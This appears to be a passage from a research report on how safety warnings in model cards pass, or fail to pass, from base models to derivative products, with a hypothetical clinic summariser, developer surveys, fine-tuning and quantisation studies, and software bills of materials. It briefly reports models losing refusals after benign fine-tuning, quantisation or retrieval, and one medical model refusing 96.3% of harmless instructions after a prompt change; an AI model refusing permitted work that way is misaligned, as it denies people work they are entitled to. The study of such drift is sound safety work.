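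The evidence about Rakuten is weaker. Rakuten (2025) announced Rakuten AI 3.0, a large model for Japanese, in December 2025 and released it the following March. Within hours, developers noticed the name of DeepSeek V3, a Chinese open model, in the configuration file, according to *中国模型，全球底座* (2026) on the Chinese technology site Huxiu. A copy of Rakuten's model card credits "the best from the open-source community" but names no base model in its description or list of technical details.

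Rakuten does not appear to have confirmed that it started from DeepSeek's model. The "model_type" entry that developers found specifies which design software should use when it loads the weights. This is strong evidence that Rakuten used DeepSeek's design, but a company could in principle adopt a design and train its own weights from scratch. The difference matters to users because faults learned in DeepSeek's training would carry over only if Rakuten also used DeepSeek's weights. A brief statement would settle the question, like the half sentence that identifies the base of RakutenAI-7B on that model's catalogue page.

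The Saudi company HUMAIN cleared up a similar question much faster. In September 2026 it launched HUMAIN M3, describing it as "100% Saudi", according to Huxiu. Commenters noticed that the model had the same total and active parameter counts as MiniMax M3, a Chinese model, and the person who had posted the announcement then confirmed that HUMAIN had built on it. The company's formal statement also named MiniMax M3 as the base, according to *MiniMax M3模型打造！沙特人工智能公司推出中企开发的阿拉伯语大模型* (2026), a Xinhua report on Sina. Readers could find the original model's documents from the statement, but not from the slogan alone.

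Other companies disclose the base model at once and still take credit for their own training. The Japanese company Sakana AI opened its announcement of *Sakana Namazu Small* (2026) by explaining that it had further trained the base version of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano. It compared the result with NVIDIA's own finished versions on 25 benchmarks. It also admitted that the new model had not improved much on questions it had to answer without searching the web. A business could therefore keep search switched on for factual work.

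These cases do not show how common undisclosed base models are. People identified the models through an identifier in network traffic, a configuration file and a distinctive set of parameter counts. A company that ran a modified model on its own servers and removed its original name would leave fewer traces, and outsiders might never find out. The public cases also involve widely publicised launches, which attract people with the skill and motivation to investigate, while a small supplier of medical software may not attract such people.

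### From publication to the screen

This evidence concerns what companies disclose, which may not reach the people it would help. Staufer and colleagues are specialists who searched websites, papers and governance documents for specific facts. An office worker using an agent to answer emails is unlikely to do the same, and will mostly see whatever appears in the product. That worker could miss a warning that counted as public in the Index but was published somewhere else.

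Even a warning on the screen may not change what the user does. In the clinic case, the software firm might add a line under every summary saying that doses may be wrong. The doctor could overlook it, or stop noticing it after the hundredth summary. A doctor who read it might take it for routine legal caution and not realise that nobody had tested the model on doses. A doctor who understood it might still be too busy to compare the summary with the original notes.

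The Index did not test any of this. Researchers could do so by randomly giving doctors the product with or without the warning and inserting a few wrong doses into the summaries. They could then ask the doctors who were given the warning what it said, to check whether they had noticed and understood it. To find out whether the warning had protected any patients, they could compare how many wrong doses each group caught. The two results could easily differ, since a doctor may remember a warning word for word and still trust the next summary.

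## What do developers in the middle read, and what do they pass on?

A warning on a base model's card reaches a product only if the developers in between read it and then repeat it or act on it. Researchers have had to ask those developers what they read and why they left something out, because model cards and code repositories show only what the developers published.

Ajibode and colleagues ran the first survey to question both sides of the handover. They call people who publish models on Hugging Face "producers" and people who build those models into GitHub projects "consumers", though one person can be both. In April and May 2026 they invited 697 producers and 1,838 consumers, and 50 and 95 answered. The response rates were therefore 7.17% and 5.17%. (The paper gives the second as 5.07%, which doesn't match its own counts.)

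With only 50 producers, a result of 22% could mean a true figure from about 13% to 35%, even if the sample were random. It wasn't fully random, because the researchers picked some people for their recent activity and could email only those with a public address. People who care about documentation may also have been more willing to answer a 15-to-20-minute survey about it. The survey can show which problems are common among active developers, but a gap of a few percentage points between the two groups means very little.

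### Choosing a model

Among the consumers, 37.5% rated documentation as critical when choosing a model, compared with 40.3% for the model's size. Only 25.0% considered it critical that the author disclose the base model, while 48.8% of producers did.

When a card lacks something they need, consumers look through GitHub, research papers and forums, run small tests, or switch to another model. One said that if doubts remained, they would use the model only "as an experimental baseline". Poor documentation can prompt some caution, but only if the reader notices the gap. The software firm in the clinic case would soon notice if the hobbyist's card had no instructions for running the model, but would be much less likely to notice that a sentence about drug dosages was missing.

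For *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025), Gao, Zahedi and colleagues interviewed 16 developers who build software on existing models, surveyed another 86 and classified 874 cases from the AI Incident Database. Five interviewees said they reviewed information about a model, such as papers or benchmark results, to understand its risks. Three said they examined the contents of datasets. Eight relied on the suppliers of their models, data or services to have taken precautions. One of these eight said that many people choose Meta's models and added, "You don't really need to think too much about the ethical side".

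These counts are the closest available evidence on how often developers consult documentation when they choose a model, but they are weak evidence. They show how many interviewees brought up the practice in an open conversation, and someone who skims every card might not have thought it worth mentioning. Gao and colleagues' survey didn't ask about the practice, because it covered only those that at least half of the interviewees had mentioned.

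Gao and colleagues conclude that developers are well aware of possible failures but often do too little about them when preparing a project and selecting a model. In the survey, 96% said it was very or extremely important to check the content of the data used to train the original model. Only three of the 16 interviewees described doing so, but the survey respondents and interviewees were different people, and it is easier to agree that a check is important than to describe having done it.

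The interviewees put more effort into later stages. Fourteen of the 16 described testing for failures, though some only tried a few randomly chosen questions. This emphasis may be reasonable, since a thorough test of the finished product can reveal faults that no upstream author knew about. But a developer who hasn't read the upstream warnings knows less about what to test for.

The incidents suggest that developers pay too little attention to unintended or irresponsible use of their software. Survey respondents rated this the least important of their concerns, although it still scored 4.21 out of 5. Such use, including excessive trust in a system's output, played a part in 30.9% of the incidents. A model card's section on out-of-scope uses is meant to prevent it. The incident reports don't show whether anyone had written such a warning, so it is unknown how many incidents a warning would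 have prevented.

Most of these developers worked on general-purpose software, and only two of the 16 interviewees worked on safety-critical systems. Developers of medical software might read more carefully.

### Looking beyond the immediate parent

In Ajibode and colleagues' survey, 27.9% of producers and 31.4% of consumers had traced a model's lineage beyond its immediate parent. These shares appear to represent 12 of 43 producers and 22 of 70 consumers, so the difference could easily be due to chance. In the clinic case, a firm that checked the hobbyist's model and its immediate parent would reach the university's card but miss the sentence about dosages, which is one step further back.

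The obstacles respondents named most often were information scattered across several sites (54.0% of producers and 42.1% of consumers) and base models that the creators had not documented (40.0% and 45.3%). To confirm what a model was made from, most producers and many consumers rely on the tags and cards on its page. Only 24.0% of producers and 14.7% of consumers audit the model manually or inspect its weights. Anyone who relies on the tags will be misled by their errors, including the missing parent models that Chen and colleagues found.

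Few consumers seem to regard this as a serious problem. Only 6.3% listed hidden or undocumented upstream models among their three main concerns about reusing models, while 42.1% listed performance that falls short of the author's claims.

Ajibode and colleagues also asked what respondents would do if they learned of a bias or security flaw in a model they had built on. Both groups relied more on testing how their own system behaves than on tracing its dependencies. One producer's answer was to "run targeted evaluations on my model". An advantage of testing is that it can show whether the flaw is still present after fine-tuning or quantisation.

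But a developer has to know that the news concerns their product before they can run a targeted test. If the software firm didn't know which base model its summariser came from, it could read about a newly discovered flaw in that model and do nothing.

### Writing for the next developer

Only 22.0% of producers said they provide complete documentation for 81–100% of the models they release. Just over half (54.0%) said they do so for at least 41% of their models. These figures are self-reported, and a producer can consider a model card complete even if it repeats none of the parent model's warnings.

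Producers and consumers also disagree about where information belongs. Ajibode and colleagues asked about 20 types of information, and the two groups' answers differed significantly for 16 of them. For example, 67.5% of producers put training settings in the README file, while 42.0% of consumers expect them in a configuration file.

Some of the disagreement may only be about names. Producers mostly put evaluation results in the README, and consumers most often look for them in the model card, but on Hugging Face these are the same file. Ajibode and colleagues conclude that authors often misplace information instead of omitting it. Misplacing a warning is probably more harmful than misplacing a training setting, because people will keep looking for a setting they need but have no reason to look for a warning they don't know exists.

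Gao and colleagues' respondents rated other people's poor documentation as their biggest challenge, tied with staff shortages at 4.26 out of 5. The ranking shouldn't carry much weight, since all the challenges scored between 3.72 and 4.26. Between 24% and 34% of respondents, depending on the type of failure, still gave low priority to documenting their own work. One interviewee mentioned using disclaimers to avoid responsibility for failures.

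*Navigating Uncertainties* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes in more detail how people write these documents, based on interviews with 17 developers of generative models in the United States and the European Union, 14 of whom fine-tune models. One developer's team pasted the same disclaimer into every card to tell readers that the team was not liable. Another developer feared that describing appropriate uses might make him accountable for misuse.

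Some developers who write warnings don't expect anyone to read them. One documented his model's ethical risks at length but never received feedback on the section about bias and limitations. Another said that people approved of such a section but "don't find it necessary". A third found model cards too long to read himself. A fourth said that users of his model often skip the documentation and ask questions on the chat service Discord. He could warn them there, but someone who later downloads a copy of the model probably wouldn't see the conversation.

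Even careful authors may not have received the information they would need to pass on. One of the most thorough cards that Tang and colleagues examined included tests for gender, race and age bias, and disclosed that the model would offer a medical diagnosis if asked. Its authors acknowledged that they knew too little about the composition of the underlying model to link their model's limitations to those it had inherited.

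### Treating harm as someone else's responsibility

One explanation for these habits is the way engineers build software. They divide a large system into modules that hide their inner workings, so that a programmer can use a module without understanding it. Widder and Nafus (2022) argue in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* that this practice also shapes what engineers feel responsible for. They interviewed 27 AI practitioners in companies, universities and open-source projects. Most acknowledged that AI could cause harm, but almost always thought that dealing with it was the job of someone elsewhere in the chain.

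People at every stage reasoned this way. One developer far upstream compared himself to a maker of pipe-making machinery whose customer produces gun barrels. An engineer in the middle, who had assembled a translation demo from existing parts, did not take full responsibility for the underlying software and expected the client who deployed the system to handle biased translations. He also assumed that the next engineer would already know about bias. Further downstream, a technical lead who made virtual-reality software for defence companies was glad that programme managers dealt with the customers.

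In the clinic case, the hobbyist could assume that the university had tested the summariser and that the software firm would test it again. The firm could assume that the card it had read listed any dangers. Both assumptions are reasonable, but together they could mean that nobody tests the model on dosages or warns the doctor.

Tang and colleagues heard similar reasoning from people who write model cards. One said his team did not have to report bias because the dataset was public, and he thought others might be checking it. Another told users in the documentation to test the model again for their own purpose. This is sound advice because only the users know that purpose, but it leaves out the faults the author had already found.

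Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, focus more on what each party can see. They use the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which a company can't see along its own supply chain, often only one or two steps away. A company that sells access to a model may not know how customers use it, and the customers may not know how it was trained or tested. The authors also point to unequal power, because large providers can impose contracts that disclaim responsibility for what happens through their services. Their argument is conceptual, and they did not measure how far companies can see.

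*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) adds that a supplier may keep a known risk confidential or may not realise it has created one, and that some risks arise only when different suppliers' components interact. *Position is Power* (2025) gives the example of system prompts, the standing instructions a company adds to a model. Several companies in a chain may add their own prompts, but each can see only its own.

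The horizon is a better explanation for paid services than for downloadable models. If a derivative's page links to its parent, a developer can reach the parent's card in one click, so lack of access isn't the reason if they don't read it. Widder and Nafus's account of developers' attitudes fits that case better.

Treating a model as a self-contained part is also technically misleading. Hopkins, Struckman and colleagues argue in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* that AI supply chains are not modular. A bias the base model learns in training can affect every product built on it, even if each developer's own work is faultless.

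Not all developers think this way. One of Widder and Nafus's interviewees said his team had removed parts of a tool that would have made it too easy to turn face detection into face recognition. Others worried about their own or their company's reputation.

### Cost, standards and demand

Ajibode and colleagues asked producers about several simpler explanations for poor documentation. The table shows the share who said each barrier always or often prevents them from documenting a model completely. The percentages are consistent with 39 respondents.

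| Barrier | Always or often |
|---|---|
| Time pressure or deadlines | 64.1% |
| Technical complexity of capturing all the details | 38.5% |
| No clear standard for what to include | 28.2% |
| Little demand for detailed documentation | 28.2% |
| Uncertainty about what is safe or appropriate to disclose | 17.9% |
| Documentation feels unnecessary for the model | 15.4% |
| Competitive concerns | 12.8% |

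A lack of resources is the explanation with the strongest support. About 25 people cited time pressure, compared with 11 for missing standards and low demand, a difference that is unlikely to be chance even in so small a group. Similarly, in Gao and colleagues' survey, 74% agreed that a lack of money and time makes it harder to deal with failures, and 83% said the same of a lack of staff.

A lack of standards seems to affect what developers test as much as what they write. One of Tang and colleagues' interviewees tested his model for gender, race and age bias because a widely used test was easy to run. He did not report on hallucinations, partly because he rarely saw companies use benchmarks for them. A template with a heading for hallucinations would not have helped him. In Gao and colleagues' survey, 85% agreed that gaps in benchmarks and evaluation were a challenge.

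Some producers see little demand for documentation, while many consumers call it critical. Both can be right if consumers rarely complain to the author. Ajibode and colleagues found that consumers instead search elsewhere, run tests or change models, so a producer may never learn that the model card was inadequate. Consumers may also want performance figures more than warnings. Developers do respond when customers ask. One of Tang and colleagues' interviewees said his company evaluates models much more extensively for specific customers than for open release.

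Neither survey tested the modularity explanation. Ajibode and colleagues' list of ten barriers did not include the belief that documentation is someone else's job, so producers could not have chosen it. The interviews show that some developers reason this way, but not how many. The explanations also overlap. One of Widder and Nafus's engineers said he had no time set aside for responsible AI and that "This is not part of the work". His answer fits both a shortage of time and a belief that the task was not his.

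Lack of time probably explains missing tests better than it explains missing inherited warnings. Testing a summariser on drug dosages could take weeks, but copying one sentence from the parent model's card and naming the source takes a minute. An author who leaves the sentence out may never have read the parent model's card, or may assume that the next developer will. A careful author might also omit the sentence because deciding whether it still applies can require the same slow tests.

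None of these studies asked authors about particular warnings they had left out. Researchers could find derivative models whose cards omit a warning from the parent's card, show each author the missing warning and ask why it was left out. They could also pay a random half of the authors for the time needed to revise their cards. If the paid authors still left out most of the parents' warnings, lack of time would not be the main reason.

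## Does an inherited warning still hold for the new system?

A model card copied word for word from the parent model can still mislead readers, because it describes the parent. "The training data contains few records of children" remains true of the parent's training data whatever changes later. "The model refuses nine in ten harmful requests" is a result from one test of one set of weights, and a new version may behave differently. "Our servers screen every answer" describes a protection that people who download the weights never receive.

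A hazard persists if the new system fails in the same way as its parent. A safety claim lapses when the evidence behind it no longer describes the system in use, even if the claim happens to be true. A new hazard comes from the modification or from how components work together, so no component's card could have listed it. The safety card proposed by Chae and colleagues includes a warning that safety properties "do not automatically transfer" to derivative models, and recent experiments show how unpredictably those properties change.

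### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a model can make almost any earlier statement about its behaviour untrue, including statements about behaviour that whoever fine-tunes it never meant to change. Research from 2023 had already found that harmless training data can weaken a model's refusals. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues tested this on a much larger scale in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026). They wrote 1,000 ordinary prompts and answers with the help of a language model, checked by hand that none concerned safety, and translated them into eight other languages. They fine-tuned six small models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families on each language, and tested 357 models, including the six originals, on 440 harmful requests.

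The table shows how often three of the models complied with harmful requests in English, before and after fine-tuning on data in three of the languages.

| Model | Before | English data | Portuguese data | Hindi data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 30.2% | 65.5% | 72.0% | 76.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 34.5% | 38.4% | 49.5% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 83.2% | 69.8% | 72.5% | 36.5% |

Someone who fine-tuned Gemma-3-1B on the English data but reported the original model's rate of compliance with harmful requests would give less than half the true rate. Gentler training settings reduced the change, but compliance still rose to 44.1%. Qwen3-0.6B seemed to become safer, but it also complied with fewer harmless requests, and Hawkins and colleagues suspect its quality had simply declined.

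In one case, fine-tuning on English data barely changed the larger Gemma-3-4B's safety in the English test. However, the version fine-tuned on Portuguese complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as the original. A developer who tested only in English would have missed this. A test of general knowledge would not have revealed it either, because its scores did not rise or fall consistently with safety. All six models were small, and larger ones may react differently.

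Damage to the model can't explain all such changes. In *Lost in Refusal* (2026), fine-tuning a small multilingual model on news summaries improved its summaries but raised its measured rate of safety drift in Korean by 4.5 percentage points. In another experiment in the paper, fine-tuning raised this rate by 14.1 points, while random weight changes of the same size had no detectable effect. Better performance on the new task therefore doesn't show that the old safety results still hold.

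Studies of medical models are closer to the clinic case. Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, found no consistent difference in safety between medical models and their general-purpose counterparts. They gave 14 medical models and their counterparts 270 harmful instructions for a simulated hospital robot. Seven of the medical models were safer. On average, the medical models broke medical ethics 3.4 percentage points less often, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the MedGemma family, the small version was less safe than its counterpart and the large version was safer.

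Other faults persist and can get worse. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) compared Qwen3-8B with a version fine-tuned on medical texts. The fine-tuned version did worse on every safety measure. The original was already poor at handling contradictions that matter for safety, and the fine-tuned version's failure rate on them was 83% higher. A warning about contradictions copied from the original's documentation would still have been true, but it would have understated the problem. The comparison covered only one pair of models.

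Most of these experiments measured whether a model refuses harmful requests, while the doctor in the clinic case needs to know whether doses are right. The experiments matter to the doctor mainly because they show that training a model for one purpose can change its other behaviour. Their figures also depend on the method. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues found in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) that conclusions about fine-tuning can change with the choice of test or automated judge, and that the judges are unreliable when a model's answers are incoherent. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) recommends repeating the fine-tuning and the tests several times, which few hobbyists are likely to do.

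### Quantisation and merging

The test scores on a model's card may not hold after quantisation, because the developer usually measured them at full precision. According to the review of earlier research in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026), quantisation makes some models refuse more and others less, depending on the method.

Twagirayezu and Mitra (2026), in *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks*, tested two general and three medical models at 16-, 8- and 4-bit precision. At 8 bits, no model lost more than 1.9% of its original score on multiple-choice medical tests, so the scores on a model card would still have been roughly right. Results varied at 4 bits. Qwen2.5-7B lost at most 1.7% of its multiple-choice scores at that precision, but its refusals of harmful medical requests fell by 17.8%. Anyone who tested only its medical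 knowledge would have missed this drop.

Some of the paper's larger percentage drops are less alarming than they look. Refusals by the medical model Meditron-7B fell by 28.3%, but only from 10.2% to 7.3% of 450 requests, or about 13 fewer refusals. BioMistral-7B's score on one exam fell by 19.7%, from 21.3% to 17.1%, but both scores are below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Qwen2.5-7B's score on medical emergencies fell by 26.8%, but the test used only 19 conversations and the model graded its own answers. Twagirayezu and Mitra call this last result preliminary.

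A product can also store the model's working memory at lower precision during a conversation, without changing the downloaded file. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) reports how several models responded to 320 harmful requests under these conditions. Gemma-2-9B refused about 72% with its memory at 8, 4 or 3 bits, but only 13.4% at 2 bits. Mixtral-8x7B refused 37.5% normally and 38.4% at 4 bits, but at 4 bits it complied with 15.8% of the requests it had previously refused. A list of refused requests copied from Mixtral's card would therefore have been wrong at 4 bits, even though the overall refusal rate would still have been accurate.

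When two models are merged, neither one's model card describes the result. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) merged each of two instruction-tuned models with its own base version, in varying proportions. As the share of base weights grew, scores for avoiding toxic text fell towards those of the base model, but scores on a test of hazardous knowledge hardly changed. An inherited warning about hazardous knowledge would therefore still have been true of the merged model, but a claim about toxicity would not.

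The paper argues that such a mixture is at least as safe as the base model, which is already public. That is plausible for the mixtures it tested, but the argument doesn't extend to a merge of two unrelated fine-tunes. In *SafeMERGE* (2025), one common merging method sometimes made models more harmful. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that developers test merged models for new weaknesses.

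### Instructions, documents, tools and other models

A card can mislead even when a downstream developer uses the model unchanged for a new purpose. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) tested models on 1,100 high-risk medical questions and found that a model's apparent safety in general use does not reliably carry over to such questions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) points out that providers update models under unchanged names, so customers who pay for access may not know that the model has changed.

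New instructions can make earlier statements about a model's safety and usefulness untrue. Nakao and Takemoto took the 17 models that had broken medical ethics most often and changed their prompts to include a reminder to behave responsibly. The average violation rate fell only from 90.1% to 84.6%. But the small version of MedGemma went from refusing 7.0% of harmless instructions to refusing 96.3%, which would have made the robot useless.

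With retrieval, a product looks up documents and adds them to the prompt. This can make a warning obsolete, for example if the card says the model knows nothing after 2024 but the product supplies current guidelines. It can also invalidate safety results. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) compared eleven models with and without retrieval and found that a safe model can produce unsafe answers even when the documents are safe. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan, 2026) tested five open models without documents, with documents that answered a harmful request, with related documents that did not answer it, and with random harmless documents. For some models, even the random harmless documents led to unsafe answers.

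A card that says "answers may be inaccurate" was probably written for a reader who can ignore a bad answer, but an agent with tools may act on it before anyone reads it. The 72 models that Nakao and Takemoto tested could make a simulated robot move around a ward and pick things up, and on average they broke medical ethics in response to 54.4% of the harmful instructions. The researchers did not test the same models without the robot, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of the tools. The AI Agent Index found that most companies publish no safety tests of their agents, so readers often have only the model's card.

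A system can fail even if each of its components works as documented. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, give a hypothetical example of a mental health chatbot for employees. An employee writes "I'm feeling overwhelmed". A database adds the person's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and another company's service classifies the case as a crisis. A language model then writes a reply suited to a crisis, and the employer receives a formal report about a moment of stress. The language model's card could not have warned of this, because the people who wrote it did not know about the database or the other service.

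### Assumptions of use

Car makers have long had to deal with parts whose suppliers don't know which vehicles they will be used in. ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, calls such a part, for example a microcontroller or general-purpose software, a "safety element out of context". The *Best Practice Guideline* from ZVEI, the German electrical industry association, explains the method for handling these parts.

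The supplier guesses which safety requirements the part will have to meet and develops it to meet them. It also lists "assumptions of use", the conditions that the rest of the system must satisfy for the part to be safe. Both lists go into a safety manual. The company that builds the part into a vehicle, called the integrator, must then take these steps:

1. Check that the requirements the supplier assumed match those of the actual vehicle.
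2. Check that the vehicle satisfies every assumption of use.
3. If either check fails, add other safety measures or choose a different part.
4. Meet any remaining safety requirements elsewhere in the vehicle.
5. Follow the manual's instructions, and justify any departure from them.

For the second step, the chip maker Microchip's *Abbreviations and Definitions* requires the integrator to verify and fulfil all the assumptions. The *Platform Safety Manual* for Eclipse S-CORE, an open-source software platform for cars, assumes that the operating system is already qualified for safety and that the integrator has dealt with hardware failures. The supplier's safety claims hold only if such assumptions are true. By contrast, someone who copies a model card can keep its claims without checking anything.

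Safety manuals can also be incomplete. An online version of the S-CORE manual still has template text where the list of operating system functions should be, and Rao and colleagues found similarly unfilled risk sections in model cards. ZVEI warns that integrators can easily overlook the work the method requires of them.

The base model's developer in the clinic case could have written "We assume that a person or a program checks every dose against the original notes." This would have been more useful to the software firm than the sentence about missing tests, because the firm would have known what to build. The developer could also have stated that its test results apply only to unmodified weights. The university broke that assumption when it fine-tuned the model. ZVEI describes these elements as parts that people reuse without modification, so the university's model and the hobbyist's would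 each be a new part that needs its own manual.

### Components without a complete specification

The method relies on the supplier to state what the part should do and show that it does. This is much harder for a model that learns from examples. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) explains that the data specifies what a learned component should do, and that nobody can collect data for every possible input. For example, nobody could write down the correct summary for every possible set of doctors' notes. The specification is therefore always incomplete, and engineers have to rely on testing.

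Protections in an AI system are also hard to check one at a time, though engineers can often do this in ordinary software. Training data added to reduce one risk can affect the measures against others, according to the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), the Indian edition of an international technical report.

Some assumptions of use are difficult to check too. A program can easily confirm that a patient is an adult or that a record is short enough, but not that the record resembles the training data. The National Academies describe the same problem in driver assistance. A system designed only for good weather may need a camera and a learned model to detect fog, and if the model misses the fog, the system may operate in it anyway.

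Safety engineers have not settled how to deal with this. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) recommended setting different requirements depending on whether people can specify a function, and proposed allowing machine learning in individual components but not for a whole system. A newer standard, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), covers AI in production vehicles. But in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (2024), Ladkin still calls it an open question how to verify learned components for safety-critical use.

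Researchers have proposed more modest versions of the method. In *CUBICS* (2026), a component's safety contract gives a separate guarantee for each situation, such as rain with high wind, expressed as a degree of belief based on the evidence. The paper tests this on single components and leaves combinations for later, although combinations are where the method is most needed in a supply chain. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes similar contracts for systems that use foundation models. It states that these contracts document a component's assumptions and intended outputs but are not guarantees in themselves.

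For language models, a related approach is the safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) explains that a safety case must state the scope in which it is valid. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) works through an example in which a company, RobotCorp, uses Google's Gemini 2.5 to write software. RobotCorp argues that the model is safe as RobotCorp has configured it, including its permissions and surrounding software, and takes the base model "as supplied". This makes clear who is responsible for what, but the argument still depends on a base model whose safety RobotCorp has not established.

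No developer appears to have published a full automotive-style safety manual for a downloadable language model. Such a manual could list conditions that ordinary software can check and require a safeguard outside the model, though it could not guarantee that a summary is correct. In the clinic case, a simple program could block any summary containing a dose that isn't in the original notes. This would catch invented doses without anyone having to define a good summary, but it would miss a real dose attached to the wrong drug.

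### Five statements from the clinic case

Suppose the base model's card contains the five statements below, and the university fine-tuned the model only on notes from adult wards. The software firm has to decide what to do with each statement before it sells the summariser.

| Statement on the base model's card | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "We did not test the model on drug dosages." | Keep | Nobody has tested the summariser on them either |
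| "The training data contains few records of children." | Keep | The university's notes did not fill the gap |
| "The model copied 99% of numbers correctly when summarising news articles." | Retest | Fine-tuning and quantisation may have changed the rate, and medical notes are different |
| "The model refused nine in ten harmful requests." | Retest | Both modifications may have changed the rate |
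| "Our servers screen every answer for harmful content." | Drop | The firm runs the model without those servers |

If the firm is unsure whether a statement still holds and can't test it, it should generally keep a warning and drop a reassurance. An outdated reassurance could lead the doctor to skip a check that a patient needed, which is worse than the unnecessary check an outdated warning causes. But the firm shouldn't keep every warning forever, because the doctor may stop reading a long list.

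The firm should also reword the statements it keeps. "We did not test the model" is ambiguous in the firm's own documents because "we" could mean any of four parties. "Nobody has tested this summariser on drug doses" is clearer, and naming the original card would let a reader check it for updates.

Retesting takes more work than one might expect. If the firm checked 300 randomly chosen doses and found no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. If the clinic's summaries contained 1,000 doses a week, up to about ten of them could be wrong. The firm would have to check about 3,000 doses without finding an error to rule out a rate above 0.1%. It would need to start again if it switched to a different quantised version, because the earlier results would describe a different model.

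None of the five statements covers what the firm added. If its application finds a patient's earlier records by surname, it could put another patient's dose in the summary. Only the firm can write a warning about that.

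## Can a bill of materials carry safety information?

The software firm in the clinic case must find a warning before it can keep, retest or drop it. It would have to follow links from one model page to the next, and repeat the search regularly to catch new warnings. Makers of ordinary software have a similar problem, because most programs contain code from many other developers. One of their main tools for dealing with it is the software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of a program's components.

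### What an SBOM lists

In July 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and 17 international partner organisations updated their guidance on what the list should contain. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) sets out 17 fields. Nine describe the SBOM itself, such as its author and date. The other eight describe each component: its name, producer, version, licence, relationships to other components, identifiers for looking it up in databases, a hash and the method used to calculate the hash. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it no longer matches if anyone changes the file.

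The relationships field can record components inside other components. Suppose a clinic's appointment program includes a web framework, which includes a library for opening compressed files. The SBOM lists all three and records which includes which. Its author can put everything in one document or link to a separate SBOM for the framework, as long as the clinic can open it. The 2021 guidance asked only for the components a program includes directly, while the new version asks for every layer. If a fact is missing, the author should state whether it is unknown or deliberately withheld.

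Most SBOMs use one of two formats, SPDX from the Linux Foundation or CycloneDX from the security organisation OWASP. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2025) reports that organisations often prefer SPDX for tracking licences and origins, and tend to choose CycloneDX for managing security flaws.

### Flaws that people discover later

An SBOM doesn't have to mention any flaws. It becomes useful when someone discovers one after the software has gone on sale:

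1. A researcher reports a flaw in the library for compressed files, and a public database publishes an entry with an identifier and the affected versions.
2. The clinic's security software compares the entry with its SBOMs and finds the library inside the appointment program.
3. The clinic needs to know whether the flaw matters in that program, since the program may never use the faulty part of the library.
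4. The program's producer publishes its answer.

The producer can answer with a VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange) document, a machine-readable statement about whether a known flaw affects a particular product. It gives one of four statuses: "affected", "not affected", "fixed" or "under investigation". The producer can update the status as its investigation proceeds without reissuing the list of components. A "not affected" status can also spare the clinic an unnecessary urgent repair.

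If an SBOM doesn't list a faulty component, CISA expects the recipient, such as a clinic, to be able to conclude that the flaw does not affect them. That conclusion is safe only if the SBOM is complete.

The evidence on completeness is mixed. CISA states that tools have improved so much since 2021 that recipients can expect accurate data, but it gives no measurements. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (Radanliev, Santos and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which different tools often produced different SBOMs from the same software. The tools differed in how they read files and worked out which components depend on which. If two SBOMs for the same software differ, at least one is wrong or incomplete, and a clinic with only one of them wouldn't notice. CISA suggests that recipients use other tools to look for components missing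 from an SBOM.

There is less evidence on whether recipients use the lists. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of people who work with software, in which only about half were familiar with SBOMs. Fewer must regularly check an SBOM against new flaws, but the survey figure doesn't show how many fewer. *AIBoMGen* also mentions immature tools, competing formats and the work of keeping a list up to date. Rajbahadur and colleagues cite research in which SBOMs shortened the time to fix flaws, though the benefit depended heavily on the quality of the tools and data.

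### Fields for warnings about models

An AIBOM extends the list to models and datasets, and both SPDX and CycloneDX now have fields for facts about them.

A working group began to extend SPDX in 2021. By May 2024 it had held 82 meetings with 92 participants, 20 of whom had attended more than six. The group considered 103 possible fields, drawing on model cards and datasheets among other sources, and kept 36. These became part of SPDX 3.0 in April 2024 as two "profiles", or sets of fields. According to Rajbahadur and colleagues, the AI profile has 20 fields, five of them required, and the Dataset profile has 18, six of them required. (The two profiles add up to 38, and the paper does not explain the difference.)

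The table shows where an author could record different kinds of safety information in each format.

| Information | SPDX 3.0 | CycloneDX |
|---|---|---|
| Limitations of a model | `limitation` | `technicalLimitations` |
| Intended use | `informationAboutApplication` for models, `intendedUse` for datasets | `useCases` |
| Risks | `safetyRiskAssessment` | `ethicalConsiderations` |
| Known bias | `knownBias` for datasets | `fairnessAssessments` |
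| Training data | a "trained on" relationship between model and dataset | `datasets` |
| Base model | a relationship between the two models | `ancestors` |

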